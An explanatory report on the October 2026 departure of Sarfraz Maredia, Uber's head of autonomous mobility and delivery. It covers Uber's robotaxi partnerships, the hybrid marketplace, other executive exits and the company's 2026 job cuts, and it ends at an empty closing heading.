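# The departure of Sarfraz Maredia, head of Uber's robotaxi business, in 2026

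## Who Sarfraz Maredia is and what his job at Uber covered

Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's global head of autonomous mobility and delivery, announced on 13 October 2026 that he would leave the company on 16 November, according to Morningstar's *Uber Robotaxi Leader to Depart Next Month* (2026). By that date he had spent about 17 months running Uber's business in robotaxis (self-driving cars that carry paying passengers) and delivery robots.

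Uber is a US company whose app connects people who want a ride, a meal or groceries with drivers and couriers. It calls the ride business Mobility and the food and grocery business Delivery, which most customers know as Uber Eats. At the end of 2025, Uber had 200 million monthly users and quarterly revenue of $14.4 billion, Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune.

Uber offers autonomous vehicles (AVs), which include robotaxis and delivery robots, in its app but does not build them. Its partners supply the self-driving technology, the vehicles or the delivery robots. In 2015 Uber set up the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) to develop its own self-driving cars, and it later sold the unit to Aurora, another developer. S&P Global (2026) divides Uber's robotaxi plans into three phases, starting with ATG, followed by partnerships and then by what it calls a hybrid asset model, in which the carmakers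 Rivian and Lucid are Uber's main US collaborators. By November 2026 Uber had more than 30 partners, according to *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026). They include the British company Wayve, the Chinese company WeRide and Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary Zoox.

### One ride, step by step

A trip in Las Vegas illustrates the division of labour. On 13 March 2026 Motional (2026), a self-driving company majority-owned by Hyundai, announced that its cars were available there through Uber. A passenger at one of the service's pickup points, such as the rideshare zone at the Resorts World casino, uses the Uber app to request an ordinary category of ride, such as UberX or Uber Comfort. Uber's software then matches the passenger with either a Motional robotaxi or a human-driven car, and the passenger pays no more for the robotaxi. If the match is a robotaxi,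 the app notifies the passenger, who can accept it or switch to a human-driven car. Passengers can improve their chances of getting a robotaxi by opting in under their ride preferences.

When the car arrives, an electric Hyundai Ioniq 5 designed for this work, the passenger unlocks it and starts the trip from the Uber app. Audio cues remind the passenger about doors and seat belts, and Motional's software drives. At launch, a safety operator (a person ready to take control) sat behind the steering wheel, but Motional expected to begin service without one in the vehicle by the end of 2026. Passengers who need help during the trip can reach a human agent through the Uber app, and Uber handles the payment. Singh describes a strategy in which developers compete over the car while Uber controls the relationship with the passenger, the booking, the dispatch and the payment.

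Somebody also has to buy the car, charge it, clean it and repair it. In Semafor's *Uber's $1 trillion plan for the post-driver world*, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said he expects large financial institutions to own the fleets in major markets and small entrepreneurs with a garage or two to own them in the suburbs. Uber would service the cars for both. The partnership model depends heavily on this forecast, since a company that owns neither the software nor the cars needs someone else to pay for each.

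In February 2026 Uber turned the servicing idea into a division, Uber Autonomous Solutions, and put Maredia in charge. The division sells partners the services around the driving: finding riders, supporting customers, managing the rider's experience in the car and running a fleet day to day. It aims to lower partners' cost per mile and get them to market faster, according to the TechCrunch report *Uber's new autonomous vehicle division is about survival and opportunity*. Uber had also committed $100 million to fast-charging stations for autonomous vehicles.

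### The hybrid marketplace

Uber uses the term "hybrid marketplace" for an app that may send either a human driver or an AV. Maredia made the case for this model at a conference in October 2025, according to Semafor's *Uber predicts more human drivers with autonomous cars* (2025). He argued that demand for rides has sharp peaks, so a company that buys enough robotaxis to meet them will have an "irrational number" sitting idle for the rest of the day.

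Suppose riders in a city need 1,000 cars on a Friday evening and 300 on a Tuesday morning. A company with only robotaxis can buy 1,000 and park 700 of them on Tuesday, or buy 300 and leave most of Friday's customers waiting. If human drivers cover the difference, 300 robotaxis stay busy on both days, and each car earns back its purchase price sooner. Maredia also predicted that Uber would have more human workers as AVs spread, partly because its ride and delivery businesses were still entering new markets.

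There is a saving wherever robotaxis are expensive to own and people are willing to drive only at busy hours. But riders who want a robotaxi can't count on getting one, and Uber has already lost a partner because of this. How often riders get one and how long they wait depend on supply density, the number of available vehicles in a given area.

### How Waymo and Tesla differ

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, develops its own self-driving technology and takes bookings through its own app in most of its cities. Tesla also offers its own self-driving vehicles. Waymo is far ahead of Tesla and everyone else in the United States, with more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*.

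Waymo has nevertheless worked with Uber. In Phoenix, it ran a pilot with just over a dozen vehicles on Uber's app, which the two companies ended in June 2026, as CNA's *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix* reported. In Austin and Atlanta, riders can get a Waymo only through Uber until January 2028, when Waymo will move both cities to its own app and compete directly with Uber there. In November 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company was making the change because a rider who opens Uber hoping for a Waymo may get a human driver, which Mawakana called "a little bit of a crapshoot". Uber said it had offered to add a dedicated robotaxi option, which Waymo reportedly declined.

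Zoox has moved in the other direction. It designed its own vehicle, without a steering wheel or pedals, and built its own app. In November 2026 it also began accepting passengers through Uber in Las Vegas, with Los Angeles to follow in 2027. A developer can therefore sell rides both ways at once, as Waymo does in Nashville through its own app and that of Uber's competitor Lyft. The choice seems to depend on how many riders a developer can attract on its own. Mawakana said Waymo entered its early partnerships because it lacked scale.

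How many developers come to the same conclusion as Waymo matters a great deal to Uber. In February 2026 the investment firm Wedbush Securities estimated that AVs put about 30% of Uber's US ride bookings and 25% of its profits at risk, mostly in the biggest metropolitan markets, as Estrada reported. Wedbush expected Waymo and Tesla to lead in the United States. Khosrowshahi has said he wants Uber to be "the largest facilitator of AV trips in the world". Maredia was largely responsible for persuading developers to stay and giving them reasons to.

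### Maredia's career

Maredia had joined Uber in September 2014 as a general manager and risen through a series of operating posts before taking that job. He ran Mobility, the ride business, in the United States and Canada as a vice president, and then Uber Eats across the Americas. Uber's official biography, *Sarfraz Maredia*, describes these as the company's two largest businesses. His Uber Eats role covered the United States, Canada and Latin America and included Postmates, another delivery app, according to Serve Robotics' *Sarfraz Maredia*.

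Before Uber, Maredia was vice president of corporate development at IQVIA, a healthcare data company. Earlier, he was a consultant at Bain & Company and an investor at the private equity firm TPG and the fund manager Dodge & Cox. None of these were engineering jobs. His only listed tie to robotics from before 2025 is a seat on the board of Serve Robotics, which makes sidewalk delivery robots. He joined the board in July 2023, while he was still at Uber Eats.

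### The reshuffle of June 2025

Maredia took charge of Uber's autonomous business, which Noah Zych had run earlier, on 2 June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Names a Top Executive to COO as Delivery Head Exits* (2025) gives the same date for a wider change in the company's leadership. Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, the head of Delivery, had decided to leave after nearly 13 years, and Khosrowshahi used the opening to put both main businesses under Andrew Macdonald, until then the head of Mobility. Macdonald became president and Uber's first chief operating officer since 2019.

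A Bloomberg account of the change, Transport Topics' *Uber Promotes Company Veteran to Chief Operating Officer*, sets out who received what. Macdonald took responsibility for Mobility and Delivery and for work that cuts across them, which a company spokesperson said included advertising, customer support and AV strategy. Three other managers joined the leadership team. Pradeep Parameswaran became global head of Mobility and Susan Anderson global head of Delivery. Maredia became global head of autonomous mobility and delivery. (Titles at Uber are somewhat loose: in its Las Vegas announcement Motional called him president of the same business.)

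AV strategy was therefore part of Macdonald's job from the day Maredia started. The spokesperson did not say explicitly that Maredia reported to Macdonald, but it is hard to read the arrangement any other way. Maredia was a senior executive running a worldwide business, but at least one person between him and the chief executive had a formal say in its direction. This affects how much of the strategy could leave with him.

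In the parts of his memo that Bloomberg quoted, Khosrowshahi did not say why Uber picked an operations manager rather than an engineer. Gore-Coty came closest to giving a reason in his farewell post, which Retail Technology Innovation Hub reproduced in *Company veteran Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty announces his departure from Uber*. He called Anderson, Maredia and Parameswaran "three of the best operators I've worked with", but this praised all three and did not explain what autonomy needed.

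The choice may not need a special explanation, because everyone Khosrowshahi promoted that day had run a part of the business. Macdonald had started at Uber as its first general manager in Toronto, Parameswaran had run Mobility in the Asia-Pacific region, and Anderson had run grocery and retail. Khosrowshahi also wanted to bring Mobility and Delivery closer together, because fewer than one in five customers used both in a given quarter. Maredia had managed large parts of each.

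The partnership model also suggests that the job was mostly commercial and operational, since that is most of the work left for Uber when Motional or Wayve writes the driving software. Maredia described this split when he introduced Uber Autonomous Solutions, saying that the developers should "focus on what they do best" and Uber would add "operational depth wherever they need it". He said this eight months after he got the job, so it shows how he understood the post, but we can only infer from it why Khosrowshahi gave it to him.

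### What the post covered and where it stopped

Uber says Maredia led its teams for autonomous marketplace and fleet operations, commercial strategy, partnerships and expansion. For the Las Vegas ride, marketplace operations means deciding how the app mixes robotaxis with human drivers, and fleet operations means keeping the cars charged, clean and on the road. Commercial strategy and partnerships cover the terms on which a company like Motional joins. Expansion means choosing the next city and starting service there.

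Most of the engineering was outside Maredia's job. Danny Guo, a vice president, led engineering for the robotaxi partnerships, maps and memberships, and reported directly to the chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga. The source for this is 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] 우버, 로보택시 총괄 엔지니어링 임원 대니 궈 퇴사*, a Korean summary of a Bloomberg report. It fits with Uber's *Praveen Neppalli Naga*, which puts Naga in charge of engineering and science strategy and of technical execution. Guo also headed AV Labs, a team that turns real-world driving data into material developers can use to train and test their software. Uber names Guo and three colleagues, but not Maredia, as the team's leaders.

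The division was less clear at lower levels. Uber's job advertisement, *Sr Staff Engineer*, placed the position in an "Autonomous Mobility & Delivery" team, the same name as Maredia's business. The engineer would work on problems such as how to give riders and restaurants a clear and safe experience when no human driver is present. Such engineers may well have answered to Naga while working alongside Maredia's managers, a common arrangement in software companies. Even so, the department included engineers as well as commercial staff.

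There is less evidence that Maredia's job covered investment. Uber has put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies that develop AV technology, including Nuro, Waabi and WeRide, but it does not list investment among his duties. In a report carried by Transport Topics in February 2026, Bloomberg interpreted Uber's promotion of Balaji Krishnamurthy, an outspoken believer in driverless vehicles, to chief financial officer as a sign of further investment. That suggests that Khosrowshahi and the finance chief decided on the large sums. Maredia probably still had a strong voice in which partners received them, since he was head of partnerships and had once been an investor.

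## What Maredia and Uber said about the departure

Maredia announced his departure in a LinkedIn post on Tuesday 13 October 2026. Dow Jones Newswires published the news at 5:59 p.m. in New York, about two hours after the US stock market closed, in a report carried by Morningstar. Uber had not yet answered a request to confirm it, but a company spokesperson spoke to Bloomberg, whose report the same day added details about where Maredia was going.

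In the passages Dow Jones quoted, Maredia described the state of the business and expressed confidence in its direction, but gave no reason for leaving. He wrote that Uber's autonomous strategy and hybrid marketplace would remain "a top priority across the entire executive leadership team". He also named two colleagues who would take over the daily work.

### "Zero to one" and supply density

According to the post, Uber had "graduated from the 'zero to one' phase of our AV journey". Technology companies use "zero to one" for getting the first version of something new to work, rather than producing more of it. The Phoenix pilot with Waymo, which the companies agreed in 2023, is a good example. Uber had to find out whether its app could send a customer a car with no driver, for meals as well as rides. The pilot's few vehicles were enough for that, and a spokesperson later called it "an intentionally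 limited deployment", as CNA reported. But a fleet that small hardly affects how long people wait for a ride in a city as large as Phoenix.

Maredia wrote that Uber would now focus on "scaling AVs in more cities and achieving higher supply density in those markets". Expanding to more cities was already company policy. When Uber launched Uber Autonomous Solutions in February, it aimed to have AVs in 15 cities worldwide by the end of 2026, according to Jacobs in *Uber launches a new division to power robotaxis behind the scenes*.

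Having more free cars per square mile shortens waits, but it is expensive. With 25 free robotaxis at random points across 100 square miles, the nearest one is on average about a mile away in a straight line. Halving that distance takes 100 cars, and halving it again takes 400, because the average distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cars per square mile.

The two aims therefore compete for the same vehicles, since a robotaxi sent to a new city can't shorten waits in an existing one. InsideEVs reported that Uber planned to have 700 robotaxis by the end of 2026 and 2,000 by the end of 2027. Spread evenly over 15 cities, each city would have about 47 at the end of the first year and 133 at the end of the second. Real fleets are distributed much less evenly, but these averages give an idea of how far Uber still had to go when Maredia wrote his post.

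Macdonald, the chief operating officer, had described the business similarly in February. According to Jacobs, he told the Financial Times that engineering advances had removed many of the old obstacles and that the remaining challenge was commercial. Maredia had spent his career on commercial and operational work, so the end of the "zero to one" phase may explain what Uber would do next, but not why the head of the business would leave then.

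### The next job

Maredia wrote that he was taking a new role outside the autonomous vehicle industry. Uber's spokesperson said he was leaving after more than 12 years for a top-level executive post at a company outside the transport industry, according to 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] 우버 자율주행 총괄 임원 마레디아, 12년 만에 퇴사*. That article is a Korean version of the Bloomberg report, translated by an AI model and checked by a journalist.

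The two accounts are compatible, but the spokesperson's is more specific. A job outside the autonomous vehicle industry could still be at an airline or a ride-hailing company with no robotaxis, but a job outside transport rules out both. The spokesperson also described the post as very senior, which Dow Jones did not mention. The Korean wording may mean chief executive, but it could also refer to other posts at the top of a company.

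The same report calls the employer a 비공개 기업, which can mean either a company the spokesperson did not identify or one whose shares do not trade publicly. The difference would affect how soon outsiders could expect to hear more, because a US company with listed shares has to tell investors when it appoints a chief executive, while a private company usually does not have to disclose the appointment.

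As of 6 December 2026, neither Maredia nor Uber appears to have publicly named his next employer. No news report appears to confirm that Maredia left on 16 November, the date he had given in advance. There is no sign that the plan changed, and companies seldom announce that someone has left on schedule.

### Who took over

Maredia said Samarth Kejriwal and Aaron Emrich would run Uber's autonomous vehicle strategy day to day. Dow Jones identified them only as Uber employees, without giving their titles or earlier roles, and did not explain how they would divide the work.

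The phrase "day to day" covers who keeps the business running, but not who decides how much to spend, which cities come first or whether to drop a partner. Macdonald already had formal responsibility for AV strategy, so those decisions could go to him. The business also had several teams under its head. An Uber job advertisement for a director of strategy and planning describes a strategy group that works with the head of the business and with separate operations and business development teams.

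Uber does not appear to have given anyone Maredia's title or his seat on the leadership team. When the company's safety chief left, Uber named no replacement and had the existing heads of safety and insurance report to Macdonald, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Safety Chief to Depart in Latest Executive Shakeup* (2025). Kejriwal and Emrich may now report to Macdonald too, although neither Maredia nor Uber has publicly said whom they report to.

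But Uber can also be slow to fill posts it intends to keep. Hindustan Times' *Uber appoints ex-Zomato CEO Rakesh Ranjan as president for India, South Asia* reported that Uber made that appointment in November 2026 after a search of more than three months, and that the new president will not start until January. If the search for Maredia's successor began on the day of his announcement and took as long, it would run into mid-January 2027. An empty post in early December is therefore weak evidence that Uber has abolished it, though a post still empty by the spring would be much stronger evidence.

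### What farewell statements can establish

Maredia and the Uber spokesperson both said that he was leaving in November for a job in a different field. Statements like these are good evidence of dates and roles because colleagues and business partners can check them, and because the executive and the company have little to gain from getting such facts wrong.

Outsiders can't check the motives behind the departure, and both sides have reasons to be polite whatever happened. A departing executive wants to keep the goodwill of former colleagues and join the next employer without having quarreled with the last one. A company whose strategy depends on partners doesn't want them to think that the person who signed them up has lost faith in it.

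A statement supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 out of 100 executives who leave on good terms express confidence in the company's strategy, and that 85 out of 100 who leave after a disagreement do the same. Someone who put the chance of a disagreement at 25% before reading Maredia's post should then lower it to about 23%, so his expression of confidence would be only weak evidence against a disagreement.

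Earlier departures from Uber give a reason for this caution, because they show that a disagreement can become public only after an executive leaves and that a farewell message can omit the reason for leaving. Thuan Pham, who had been chief technology officer for seven years, told Bloomberg shortly after leaving that he had disagreed with Khosrowshahi's approach to self-driving cars, according to Verdict's *uber cto quits with no replacement in sight*. Pham's successor, Sukumar Rathnam, left after about a year, and neither his email about the departure nor Khosrowshahi's gave a reason.

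### Four possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that Maredia got a better job. If so, his new post should be more senior, his departure should be orderly, and his new employer should eventually announce an appointment that began soon after he left Uber. The spokesperson's account fits the first expectation, since Maredia ranked below Macdonald and Khosrowshahi at Uber and a post at the very top of another company would probably be a promotion. The departure also looks orderly, because the announcement came 34 days before his planned last day and two people were ready to take over.

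This is the only one of the four explanations that either side has offered, and so far it has the most support. But it is incomplete, because an executive who has lost an argument or expects to lose a post also looks for another job, and may find a very good one. We can't tell from the new job whether Maredia would have stayed if things at Uber had been different.

Alternatively, a reorganisation may have made his post redundant. On 2 September, six weeks before the announcement, Khosrowshahi (2026) told employees in a memo, *Building a simpler, faster Uber*, that the company would cut about 10% of its staff, remove layers of management and make it clearer who was responsible for what. On paper, a global head between the chief operating officer and the people running the business day to day is the kind of layer such a programme removes. If that happened, we would expect Uber to drop the title,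 divide the work among existing managers and describe the exit as part of a restructuring.

The evidence on whether Uber cut Maredia's job is mixed. Existing employees have taken over the daily work, and the title appears to be vacant. But Khosrowshahi wrote that Uber had already told everyone affected by the cuts, apart from employees in countries with a required local process. If Maredia was among those told, he knew by early September and waited until October to announce it. That is possible, but neither he nor the spokesperson mentioned it. Uber was also cutting jobs partly so that it could put some of the savings into self-driving cars, according to *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That makes it unlikely that Uber wanted to shrink the autonomous business as a whole, although it could still have decided that the business needed one fewer manager.

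The spokesperson's wording counts slightly against redundancy. When Uber dismissed two senior managers from its data-labelling business in July, a spokesperson said their exits were part of a broader leadership transition there, according to Asianet Newsable's *Uber Reportedly Sees Broader Leadership Transition*. For Maredia, the spokesperson cited a new job. Alternatively, he may have resigned first, and Uber may then have decided it could do without a global head. His departure would then have led to the reorganisation, but the organisation chart would look the same as if the reorganisation had come first.

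By early December, there were no public signs that Maredia had left over a disagreement about strategy, such as a change of course by Uber shortly before or after his departure, later criticism from him like Pham's, or a move to a competitor with a different approach. Maredia wrote that he remained confident in the strategy, and Uber kept to it, adding Zoox to its app in November, as Singh reported. Because he was leaving the industry altogether, his next job doesn't indicate what he thought Uber should have done.

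Uber's sale of its whole stake in Serve Robotics in August, before the announcement, might have caused friction. Maredia had sat on the delivery-robot company's board, and Uber sold the stake after the two companies' plans diverged, according to The American Bazaar's *Uber sells entire stake in Serve Robotics, citing ‘different goals’* (2026). But there is no public evidence that Maredia opposed the sale, and as head of the business he may well have recommended it. The case for a disagreement therefore depends on the fact that executives often keep disagreements private, which applies to almost every departure.

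The last possibility is that Uber's leaders, or Maredia himself, were disappointed with the results. We would then expect missed targets, followed by a quick exit or a successor from outside with orders to change things. Uber did have setbacks. Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026) describes visible strain in Uber's relations with Waymo since July. UA.News' *Uber announced the launch of driverless robotaxis in 2027* reports that the launch of the robotaxi Uber is developing with Lucid and Nuro slipped from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027.

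Uber gave Maredia's daily work to two of its own people and announced no change of direction. The Lucid delay became public in November, after he had said he was leaving, and it isn't publicly known when Uber's leaders learned of it. Maredia said the business had "graduated", which suggests success, but he was assessing his own work. The number of cities, cars and paid trips Uber added while he was in charge would be a better test.

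## Other departures and job cuts at Uber in 2025 and 2026

In the Korean version of Bloomberg's October report, 황 wrote that Maredia was joining a series of executives who had left the division since the start of the year. If several leaders of the autonomous business did leave within ten months, a good job offer would be a less convincing explanation for his exit, because something inside the business might have been driving people away.

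The earlier leavers are hard to identify. None of the senior people publicly known to have left Uber between January and early October 2026 worked in Maredia's business. The nearest candidates are two managers in data labelling, a division that prepares material for training AI models, including video footage for driverless cars. The claim may also have become narrower in the machine translation. In November 황 wrote only that executives had been leaving Uber one after another, and that is easier to confirm. The main exits apart from Maredia's were these:

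| Public since | Executive and role | Years at Uber | Stated reason | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, head of Delivery | Nearly 13 | His own decision | Susan Anderson, under Andrew Macdonald |
| 18 December 2025 | Gus Fuldner, head of safety and core services | More than 10 | None reported | Macdonald, and the technology and product chiefs |
| 4 February 2026 | Prashanth Mahendra-Rajah, chief financial officer | Just over 2 | A chance to serve the United States | Balaji Krishnamurthy |
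| 11 May 2026 | Nikki Krishnamurthy, chief people officer | Joined early in Khosrowshahi's tenure | None given | Jill Hazelbaker |
| July 2026 | Naga Kasu (engineering) and Pankaj Kamat (product), data labelling | More than 10 each | Dismissed in a "broader leadership transition" | None reported |
| 4 November 2026 | Jill Hazelbaker, president | 11 | A job elsewhere | None reported |
| 9 November 2026 | Danny Guo, vice president for engineering and science | Long-serving, exact figure not reported | None reported | None reported |

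Two executives who ran more separate parts of Uber also left. Lior Ron, who ran the trucking subsidiary Uber Freight, became chief operating officer of Waabi, according to Uber Freight's *Rebecca Tinucci*, which introduces his successor. Jha's *Who is Rakesh Ranjan?* reports that Prabhjeet Singh stepped down as president for India and South Asia in June 2026 and now runs OpenAI's Indian operations. India is Uber's third-largest market by number of trips.

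### Danny Guo and the engineering side of the partnerships

Guo's exit matters most for robotaxis. According to 황, Bloomberg reported on Monday 9 November, citing an email sent to employees that day, that Guo would leave the following Monday, 16 November. Maredia had given the same date for his own last day, so Uber was due to lose the commercial head of its robotaxi partnerships and their engineering lead together.

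A partnership needs both commercial and technical work. For the Las Vegas service, Uber had to agree terms with Motional and make its app find a Motional car, send it to the right kerb and unlock it for the right passenger. Guo's teams also handled maps, which probably matter more when a passenger can't phone the driver and ask them to come round the corner. A dispute over late pickups could easily involve both the contract and the software.

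With Maredia and Guo gone, such a dispute moves up a level, at least for a while, with Macdonald handling the contract and Praveen Neppalli Naga, the chief technology officer, handling the software. Both men have many other responsibilities. Naga took on more engineering teams when Fuldner left, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Safety Chief to Depart in Latest Executive Shake-Up*.

Uber does not appear to have publicly named anyone to take over Guo's work. By default, the teams would report to Naga until he appoints someone. AV Labs should be easier to hand over because Guo shared its leadership with three colleagues. Responsibility is clearer on the commercial side, which Kejriwal and Emrich run day to day.

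Guo also left with much less public notice than Maredia, seven days compared with 34. Guo may have told Naga weeks earlier, so the exit was not necessarily hurried, but partners who first learned of it from the news had little time to ask who their new contact would be.

The shared last day may reflect Uber's pay or share-release dates rather than a joint decision. Companies often fix such dates in advance, and executives have good reason to leave just after one. Mahendra-Rajah gave up the finance post on Monday 16 February, the same weekday and day of the month as the shared date. If Uber's leavers tend to choose the 16th, two people who both leave in the last quarter of a year have a one in three chance of picking the same day, compared with one in 13 if they choose freely among that quarter's Mondays. Three exits are too few to establish such a habit, but they are enough to make the shared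 date weak evidence of coordination.

### Resignations, dismissals and promotions

Kasu and Kamat are the only people in the table whom Uber reportedly dismissed. Both had spent years on the main ride and delivery businesses before moving to data labelling, which Uber made a division in 2024. The division's customers included Alphabet and Aurora, according to a Bloomberg source cited by Asianet Newsable. Kasu and Kamat's work therefore helped companies that develop self-driving vehicles, but through a different business from Maredia's. Uber's spokesperson said the division was doing well, so it is unclear why its leaders were changed.

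Hazelbaker's exit looks the most clearly voluntary. Uber said she would step down on 30 November for an external opportunity, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), an automated summary of Uber's filing with the US securities regulator. UA.News' *Prezeska Ubera Jill Hazelbaker przejdzie do OpenAI*, citing Fortune, reported that she was joining OpenAI as chief corporate affairs officer, after turning down the same job in the spring. She and Singh were both Uber presidents, one of the whole company and the other of a region, and both chose OpenAI in the same year. Demand from AI companies for experienced managers is enough to explain both moves, regardless of what was happening in the robotaxi business.

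Ron's move to Waabi also suggests that he did not believe Uber's partnership model was failing. Uber is a major investor in Waabi, and Waabi has agreed to put at least 25,000 robotaxis on Uber's app, according to Estrada.

The finance chief's exit is harder to classify. Mahendra-Rajah told investors that a new opportunity had come up to "serve America". But Uber's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 4 February says that the company would treat his exit as a "qualifying termination" under its severance plan. Such plans normally pay executives whose employer ends the job, or who resign because the employer has made it much worse, not those who leave for something better. Uber may have been generous to a colleague leaving on good terms, or the two sides may have agreed that he should go. The filing rules out disagreements over accounting or financial disclosure, but not over other matters,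 such as how much to spend on robotaxis.

Of these departures, Nikki Krishnamurthy's comes closest to a case where one executive's promotion displaced another. Uber announced in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 11 May that she had stepped down and that Hazelbaker, until then head of marketing, communications and public policy, would take over her responsibilities immediately. The filing gives no reason for the exit and mentions no new job, only a period as an adviser. Khosrowshahi praised Krishnamurthy warmly and said that Uber needed Hazelbaker's experience for a period of rapid change, including the growth of autonomous vehicles.

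OpenAI approached Hazelbaker in the spring. Uber promoted her in May, with share and option awards worth $5 million in total, and she stayed less than seven more months. Uber may have enlarged her job to keep her, though neither company has said so. If it did, Krishnamurthy lost hers partly because of OpenAI's approach to Hazelbaker.

According to the official account, Gore-Coty's exit went in the opposite order, because he decided to leave before Macdonald was promoted. Balaji Krishnamurthy's promotion to finance chief could have been a cause or a result of Mahendra-Rajah's exit, and the severance terms don't show which.

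There is no clear public reason why Fuldner and Guo left. Fuldner left while Uber faced thousands of US lawsuits from passengers who said their drivers had sexually assaulted or harassed them. Uber had won the first jury trial in September 2025, and more trials were due early in 2026. Transport Topics mentioned the lawsuits as background but did not report that they had led to Fuldner's exit. Uber at first placed the heads of safety and insurance under Macdonald, then gave Hazelbaker the safety operations in May. Safety will have had three leaders in under a year, and it needs a fourth because Hazelbaker is leaving.

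### The job cuts of September 2026

On 2 September Uber announced that it would cut about 3,300 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff. These were its largest cuts since May 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand for rides and it cut 6,700 jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Uber to lay off 10% of its workers* (2026). In his memo to employees about the new cuts, Khosrowshahi acknowledged that business was good.

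Khosrowshahi blamed the company's growth for the cuts. Revenue had nearly tripled in a little over five years, and the organisation had gained layers of managers, overlapping teams and unclear responsibilities. Employees had complained in surveys that debates took too long and that they did not know who could make decisions. He wrote that Uber had cut jobs that consisted mainly of coordination and given the remaining managers more people to manage. The number of employees seven or more layers below him fell by 20%, and the number of teams with only one or two people under a manager fell by nearly half.

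The number of layers in a company depends on how many people report to each manager. If every manager in a company of 34,000, about Uber's size before the cuts, had exactly four direct reports, the company would need eight levels below the chief executive. With eight reports each, it would need only five. Real companies are less regular, but the arithmetic shows why merging very small teams removes managers as well as layers, and why a company can cut many management jobs while keeping most of its other employees.

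Macdonald also merged the three teams that ran restaurant, retail and direct deliveries, so that one manager in each country would be responsible for the profits of all three. Uber wanted to concentrate its global teams in New York and San Francisco and have only about 1% of employees fully remote.

One worker who lost a job in the cuts rejected the explanation about management layers and blamed AI, believing Uber had realised that AI products could replace many employees, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Khosrowshahi did not cite AI, and a spokesperson had denied that it was behind a smaller round of cuts in June. But LiveMint's *Uber cuts 23% of HR, People division as new president takes over* reported that Uber had said in May it would hire more slowly because of its own use of AI. So AI was already affecting how many people Uber thought it needed, even if it did not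 determine who lost a job in September.

Adam Ballantyne, an analyst at the Uber shareholder Cambiar Investors, connected the cuts to robotaxis instead. He told Reuters that a growing autonomous business needs a different type of employee than a business built around human drivers. Khosrowshahi did not make that claim in his memo, but he listed building "the autonomous future" among the things Uber wanted to spend more on. The company already planned to put more than $10 billion into robotaxis.

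It is not publicly known whether the cuts reached the autonomous teams. The memo lists the delivery groups and a set of engineering teams as examples of what Uber had merged, and contains nothing about cuts to Maredia's business. In June Uber was still advertising more than 800 jobs, some of them for turning robotaxis into a commercial service, and self-driving cars were due to receive some of the savings from September. But the rules on small teams, remote work and office locations applied to the whole company, and a fast-growing business with staff in many cities probably had small teams. Some people in the autonomous business probably lost their jobs or had to move, but there is no sign that Uber cut it as deeply as the rest of the company.

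The engineering merger may have affected Guo. Uber was combining the engineers and scientists of Core Services, which serve several parts of the company, to match how it already organised Mobility and Delivery. Guo was a vice president for both engineering and science, and maps and memberships serve rides as well as deliveries. A merger can leave two managers competing for one post, but it can also give one of them a bigger job, and Guo's title might equally mean that he had gained from it. Khosrowshahi wrote that Uber had chosen one big change over several small ones and that the decisions were now made. If so, an exit ten weeks later is less likely to have been a delayed part of the same programme.

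In June, three weeks after her promotion, Hazelbaker made narrower cuts, removing 23% of the jobs in the division that covers human resources, recruitment and offices. The cuts affected less than 1% of Uber's workforce, or fewer than about 340 people, many of them senior. In a memo to staff, she complained of fragmented teams and unclear ownership, much as Khosrowshahi did in his September memo. Uber had been removing managers for months before Maredia announced his exit, starting in a division that has little to do with robotaxis.

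### How many exits would be normal

A list of executive departures looks alarming partly because the news covers executives who leave but usually not those who stay. To tell whether departures are unusually frequent, readers would need to know how many people held posts of similar rank and how often such people leave in an ordinary year.

Finance chiefs at large US companies stay for about 4.7 years on average, according to figures Estrada cites from the search firm Crist Kolder Associates. If other senior executives stay about as long, roughly 21% of senior posts change hands each year. At Uber, Nelson Chai was finance chief from 2018 to 2023, and Mahendra-Rajah held the post for a little over two years.

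Between June 2025 and November 2026, six people who ran a main business or a company-wide function left or said they would: Gore-Coty, Fuldner, Mahendra-Rajah, Nikki Krishnamurthy, Maredia and Hazelbaker. If Uber has 15 such posts, an invented but plausible figure, just under five would become vacant in 18 months at the average rate, and six or more would do so by chance about a third of the time. With only ten posts, six exits would happen by chance about one time in ten. Six exits are probably a little less unusual than either calculation suggests, because the period starts and ends with an exit, which makes the rate look higher than it would over a period chosen in advance.

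So turnover at the top of Uber may have been somewhat high, but it was not extraordinary. Including vice presidents, directors and regional heads doesn't strengthen the case that it was, because the number of comparable posts grows much faster than the number of known departures. Uber has 34,000 employees and a great many directors, and most directors' departures are never reported in the news.

Gore-Coty, Fuldner, Kasu, Kamat, Hazelbaker and Maredia had spent more than 60 years at Uber between them, and the company lost that experience whether they resigned or it pushed them out. Uber tends to fill gaps from inside or divide the work among existing leaders, and Macdonald has taken a share more than once. Rakesh Ranjan, who will take over in India in January, is an exception.

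The departures of Maredia and Guo are stronger evidence of a pattern than the company-wide list, because the two worked on the same partnerships. At a rate of 21% a year, a particular executive has slightly less than a 2% chance of leaving in any given month, so it would be unlikely for Guo to leave in the same month as Maredia for unrelated reasons. But other colleagues' exits would also have attracted attention. If ten colleagues were equally important to the robotaxi business, the chance that at least one would leave in that month is about one in six.

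Maredia and Guo may also have left for a shared reason other than a loss of faith in robotaxis. Uber had just reorganised its managers, both men had skills that other employers wanted, and Guo may have reconsidered his own plans when Maredia announced his. A third exit from the partnership teams in the next few months, especially by Kejriwal or Emrich, would be much harder to attribute to chance.

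## What Uber's robotaxi business achieved while Maredia ran it

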